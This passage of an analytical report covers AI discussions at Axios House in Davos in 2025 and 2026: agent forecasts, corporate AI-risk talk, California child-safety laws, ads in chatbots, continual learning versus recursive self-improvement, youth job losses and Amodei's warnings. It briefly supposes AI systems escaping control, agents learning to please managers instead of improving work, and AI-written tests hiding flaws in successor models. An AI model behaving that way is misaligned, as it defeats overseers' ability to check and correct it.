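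Workday, which sells software for managing employees, sponsored the session and had its own segment on how AI can learn a person's work and help with it. There is no evidence that Workday influenced the recap, and a writer covering two guests at a workplace event might have chosen the same theme unprompted. The Future of Life Institute has since used the paid format too. Its web page *Axios House SXSW* (2025) lists a View From the Top conversation at another Axios venue.

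### How the forecasts about agents held up

Weil's prediction came true, in a narrow sense, within two days. On 23 January OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used its own web browser to fill out forms, order products and make reservations. Weil was OpenAI's product chief, so his forecast had been close to a launch announcement. Only American subscribers paying $200 a month could use Operator at first, and Morrone's newsletter noted that every task in the demonstration was already easy without AI. Users also had to type in passwords and monitor the agent's use of their credit cards, which took up much of the time they saved.

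Wider adoption took longer. In January 2026 Fortune (2026) reported from Davos that "this will actually be the year of agentic AI", implying that 2025 had not been. It also said that agents now appeared good enough to replace employees or help them significantly. By December 2026 agents could often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Weil was therefore right about the direction but expected the effect too soon, while Centoni's "long time" now looks too long, at least for programming.

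Benioff's claim is harder to check because a company could meet it by using a single agent, and it doesn't specify how many people would still work there. Axios' *CEOs will become CQOs in the AI era, HAI senior fellow says* (2026) reported that Brynjolfsson returned to the Axios stage on 20 January 2026. He had seen little effect on productivity in 2025, and by the time he returned he had figures on jobs.

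## How did the 2026 sessions treat AI risk?

On Monday 19 January 2026, the day before Brynjolfsson's return, Axios held a session in Davos called "Managing Risk in an Era of Innovation", sponsored by the data-security company Rubrik. Axios advertised it as a discussion of how leaders balance rapid growth with risk management, and how they can monitor and reduce AI risks "while rolling out new digital tools at scale", a phrase that takes the rollout for granted. Courtenay Brown interviewed Antonio Neri, who runs Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), a maker of servers and networking equipment. Ina Fried interviewed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer.

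### The risk session

Neri didn't think the tension between ethics and the speed of AI was a reason to slow its development. The interviewer had raised the idea of slowing down, according to Axios' *"You have to take control of your destiny" in today's AI world*. Neri thought the private sector should be "part of the solution, and not wait for governments to solve the problem". Lehane agreed that companies building frontier models have a responsibility to "get it right at the front end".

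The recap names few risks, although the session was about managing them. Neri's list of new challenges was "space, power, cooling, bias", followed by regulation and compliance. Most of these are problems for a company running AI, and only bias is clearly a harm that AI does to other people. Axios adds security and privacy in its own words, and Lehane talked about children using chatbots. The recap doesn't mention people losing control of AI, criminals using it for cyberattacks or weapons, or fake political content. The speakers may have discussed some of these on stage, since the recap quotes only a few minutes of talk.

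In the paid segment, Bipul Sinha, Rubrik's chief executive, talked about jobs but didn't present AI's effect on them as a risk. He said that AI had "ended the knowledge economy" and that AI workers would take over "anything that data can decide". Humans would be left to "connect new dots", and AI would then absorb whatever they discovered. He concluded that "the AI work is going to be huge". In the quoted remarks, he doesn't mention data security, which is Rubrik's business.

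Lehane also said that "roughly 850 million people" used ChatGPT "on a regular daily basis", a figure Axios printed without a correction. He almost certainly meant weekly, because ProPakistani (2026) gives OpenAI's count for October 2025 as 800 million weekly users, and OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) put it at more than 900 million on 27 February. Small failure rates matter even if the figure is weekly, because a safeguard that fails one user in a thousand would fail 850,000 people.

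### What became of the California proposal

Lehane's main example of company responsibility was a proposed California ballot measure on children and AI. OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a non-profit that campaigns on children's use of media, had been promoting rival measures. Ten days before the session, they announced that they would back a joint one, as KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot Measure* reported. Lehane said it would introduce age verification, move under-18s to a suitable model, give parents controls and ban companion bots for children. He hoped to take it to other states and abroad, and eventually to see federal legislation.

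He made the measure sound stricter than it was. The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk, 2026) would have required companies to estimate a user's age range, which is less demanding than verifying it. The official summary published by the California Secretary of State doesn't mention a ban on companion bots. Common Sense Media's earlier measure would have prohibited companies from distributing "certain 'companion chatbots'" to children, but the joint measure would mostly have regulated how chatbots behave. For example, companies would have had to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human or encouraging a child to rely on it alone for emotional support.

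The joint measure also changed who could enforce the rules. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reported that Common Sense Media's original version let individuals sue, while the new one relied on the state attorney general and financial penalties. By March, at least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations of teenagers that they linked to ChatGPT. That month a coalition of child-safety and civil-society groups sent OpenAI a letter asking it to withdraw the measure, writing that "a company with this record does not get to write the rules". EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation that signed the letter, said the measure would limit families' ability to sue.

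Californians never voted on the measure. It needed 546,651 signatures by 20 August, and the Secretary of State listed it as failed the next day. The legislature passed its own bill on chatbots and children, SB 1119, on 31 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September. The law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the law sets time limits for minors and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies that fail to act could face legal liability.

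OpenAI supported the bill, which O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, presented as building on the ballot measure. Both include age checks, parental controls and independent audits. The company also tried to influence the bill. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, citing Politico, reported that Altman had tried to speak to the governor in the week before the bill passed, and that late amendments narrowed the situations in which families could sue. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two men spoke directly, and there is no evidence that Altman caused the amendments.

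This history partly supports Lehane. On 18 August, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens with safeguards that users can't switch off, before the law required such safeguards. A developer can change its product faster than a legislature can pass a bill. But by August ChatGPT was more than three and a half years old and families were already suing, so these safeguards came too late to count as "the front end".

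Other state laws cover the developers of frontier models more directly. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, less than three weeks before the session. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. Both laws partly follow the argument for company-led safety, since each developer writes its own safety plan, but a developer that ignores its reporting duties faces a fine. Neri presented a choice between acting and waiting for governments, which leaves out this arrangement, where companies act first and governments check that they have.

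### Hassabis on ads and competition

Fried interviewed Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on Wednesday 21 January. OpenAI had announced the week before that it would test advertising in ChatGPT, and Hassabis was "a little bit surprised" that it had moved so fast. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads*, he said there was nothing wrong with ads in general. But he worried that people expect an assistant to work for them, and he thought no one had fully worked out how ads fit into that. He considered search different because a query makes clear what the user wants. OpenAI says that advertisers won't influence ChatGPT's answers, although users' conversations will help determine which ads they see.

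Lehane had given OpenAI's side two days earlier, saying that most people use ChatGPT for free, "almost like it's a public utility", and that something has to pay for the computing power. Google was under less pressure to find the money. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, told Axios House that the company had the financial strength to keep investing, and Fried's newsletter explained that Google can spread the cost of AI across businesses that include ads on YouTube. Hassabis could keep ads out of Gemini, Google's assistant, partly because Google sells so many elsewhere. He also made the point in a separate Davos interview with Sources, so he was probably happy to have it reported.

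Hassabis's most important claim about risk was that commercial pressure was "actually driving the right type of behavior". Business customers want guarantees about safety, security and how a system handles sensitive data, and a developer that can't provide them loses sales. He thought meeting these demands could be a "training run" for handling the far greater risks of more autonomous agents.

This is plausible for harms that fall on the customer. A bank that buys an AI agent will care a lot about whether it leaks account details, and the controls that stop a leak might also help contain a more capable agent. The bank has much less reason to pay for tests of whether the same model could help someone make a weapon, because the victims would be other people. Practice also works best when mistakes are survivable and easy to notice. A company can learn from an agent that deletes the wrong files,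 but it might not get a second chance if a system escapes its control.

Hassabis had sounded more worried about competition in February 2025, when he told Axios during the AI Action Summit in Paris that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe. *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* reports his view that rules work only if most countries agree to them. The United States and Britain had just refused to sign the summit's communiqué, and he thought the world's record on climate change "doesn't bode well". He also asked how to stop "bad actors" from repurposing general-purpose AI, since more useful agents would also be more dangerous in their hands.

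Hassabis's two positions are compatible if he meant different kinds of competition. In Paris he was mainly talking about countries, which might weaken their rules to get ahead, and in Davos about companies trying to win cautious customers. But the same developers face both kinds. A laboratory that takes an extra six months to test a model may please a bank, but gives its rivals six months to catch up. In his published remarks from Davos, Hassabis doesn't explain which pressure would be stronger when they conflict.

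He did say that institutions, governments and businesses weren't ready for AGI. He saw "good news" in his expectation that AGI would arrive in five to ten years, later than peers at Anthropic and OpenAI who thought it might arrive in 2026 or 2027. He predicted that as agents became more autonomous, more of the world would see that "we need to get our act together". The extra time helps only if people use it to prepare, and his prediction about agents relies on warning signs that are clear enough to persuade governments and early enough for them to act.

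### Continual learning and recursive self-improvement

Hassabis also told Fried that Google was looking into models that keep learning "out in the wild" after training, which researchers call continual learning. According to Axios, he said this would be "extraordinarily useful" for agents and in the workplace. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, and developers normally leave them fixed once the model is in use. A chatbot can consult saved notes or earlier messages, but it doesn't learn a job the way a new employee does. In an interview published by CMSWire, Hassabis listed continual learning among the one or two big breakthroughs that AGI might still need. He told Kantrowitz (2026), in an interview elsewhere in Davos, that the problem "has not been cracked yet".

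Fried's follow-up story, Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*, says the technical name for this approach is recursive self-improvement. But that term means something different: AI helping to build better AI, which then helps to build the next. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published a report on recursive self-improvement that month called *When AI Builds AI*. CSET's *AI could soon improve on its own* (2026) describes leading companies using their own systems to speed up research, "with each generation of AI systems contributing to building the next generation".

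Continual learning and recursive self-improvement can each happen without the other. An agent that gradually learns how one law firm files its documents is learning continually, but it isn't speeding up AI research. A model with fixed parameters can write code and design experiments for its successor without learning anything itself. In Fried's story, Hassabis was describing continual learning, while Altman's plan for a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 is a step towards recursive self-improvement. So is the start-up that Richard Socher, the chief executive of You.com, was launching. Socher said that "AI is code, and AI can code", and that closing that loop could automate the scientific method.

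The two ideas could reinforce each other, since a model that learned from its own experiments would probably become a better AI researcher. But they cause different problems for anyone trying to check whether a model is safe.

Continual learning makes test results go out of date, because a model that learns from its users after release is no longer the version the developer tested. Two companies could buy the same agent and have noticeably different ones a year later. A malicious user might also teach an agent something harmful. The developer could test every copy regularly or restore an old version, but restoring an old version would erase the learning that made the agent useful.

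With recursive self-improvement, each finished model can stay fixed while testers examine it, but new models may arrive faster than people can study them. Staff may also understand less about how AI built each one. If AI systems also help write the tests, a flaw in one generation could hide flaws in the next. Much of this happens inside companies before they release anything. The CSET researchers found that policymakers lack reliable information about how far companies have automated AI research and depend too much on what companies volunteer. They recommended more transparency and targeted reporting, but warned that badly designed requirements could backfire.

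AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind system, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, but Hassabis cautioned that the real world is "way messier, way more complicated than the game". The rules of chess determine who has won, which provides a measure of whether a system has improved. An office has no equivalent rules, so an agent learning there could get better at pleasing its manager without getting better at the work.

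### Values, jobs and the bubble

Dina Powell McCormick was eight days into her job at Meta when Mike Allen interviewed her on the Monday. Axios' *Meta's Dina Powell McCormick calls for AI rivals to center "humanity"* (2026) reports that she wanted technology companies to agree on "core values", including safety standards, energy use and "smart regulation". She called AI a "group sport", and explained this by talking about the energy, large cloud companies and governments that AI needs to grow, rather than about rivals cooperating on safety. She was also sure that "nothing can stop that now", an assumption Max Tegmark had challenged at Axios House a year earlier. In the published remarks, she didn't specify a safety standard that Meta would accept or what would happen to a company that broke it.

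On 20 January, Brynjolfsson told Fried that jobs for workers aged 22 to 25 in fields such as software engineering and call centres had declined by 13% in his team's original study and by about 16% in an update. Jobs for senior workers hadn't declined much. Axios also quotes him as saying that the drop was steeper where companies used AI to automate work, and that employment grew among those using it to augment what they did.

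The recap dates the original study to late 2024, but Brynjolfsson and two colleagues published it in August 2025. The 13% figure is the decline in young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI relative to less exposed ones, not the share of those jobs that disappeared. The study used payroll records from ADP, which sponsored the session. In ADP's paid segment, its chief economist, Nela Richardson, said that AI's real potential was in eliminating tasks, not jobs. Her claim and the study's finding can both be true, because if AI takes over the tasks that companies used to give beginners, companies have less reason to hire beginners.

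The other worry was financial. May Habib, who runs the AI company Writer, said on the Monday that OpenAI and Anthropic were each valued at more than Salesforce, Adobe, Databricks and Snowflake combined. Snowflake's chief executive, Sridhar Ramaswamy, warned that a correction would bring down the entire stock market, including Snowflake, although he thought a bubble that revived the power industry would leave something useful behind. Investors were not yet put off, and five weeks later OpenAI announced $110 billion in new investment.

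### Amodei's warnings elsewhere in Davos

Anthropic's Dario Amodei made the starkest statements of the week at other venues. Axios' *Trump, AI at Davos* (2026) reports that he described a "nightmare" to Emma Tucker, editor of the Wall Street Journal. In it, about 10 million people, 7 million of them in Silicon Valley, would "decouple" from everyone else and enjoy economic growth of as much as 50%. He told Bloomberg that letting China buy advanced American AI chips was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". On a World Economic Forum podcast, he said AI would help cure cancer but that there were "immense and grave risks".

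Amodei had commercial interests too. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers that would use those chips, and warning about AI's power also advertises Anthropic's products. But he predicted serious harm from the technology his own company builds, and that prediction is harder to explain as marketing than Neri's list of cooling and compliance problems.

Amodei wasn't among the eleven people whose Axios House interviews Fried listed in her newsletter on 22 January, but Axios covered him after the Forum ended. On 26 January he published his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' AI newsletter summarised as a warning of "civilization-level damage" unless people intervene quickly and wisely. The same day he appeared in the first episode of an Axios video series and named three things that Congress should do to prevent a disaster.
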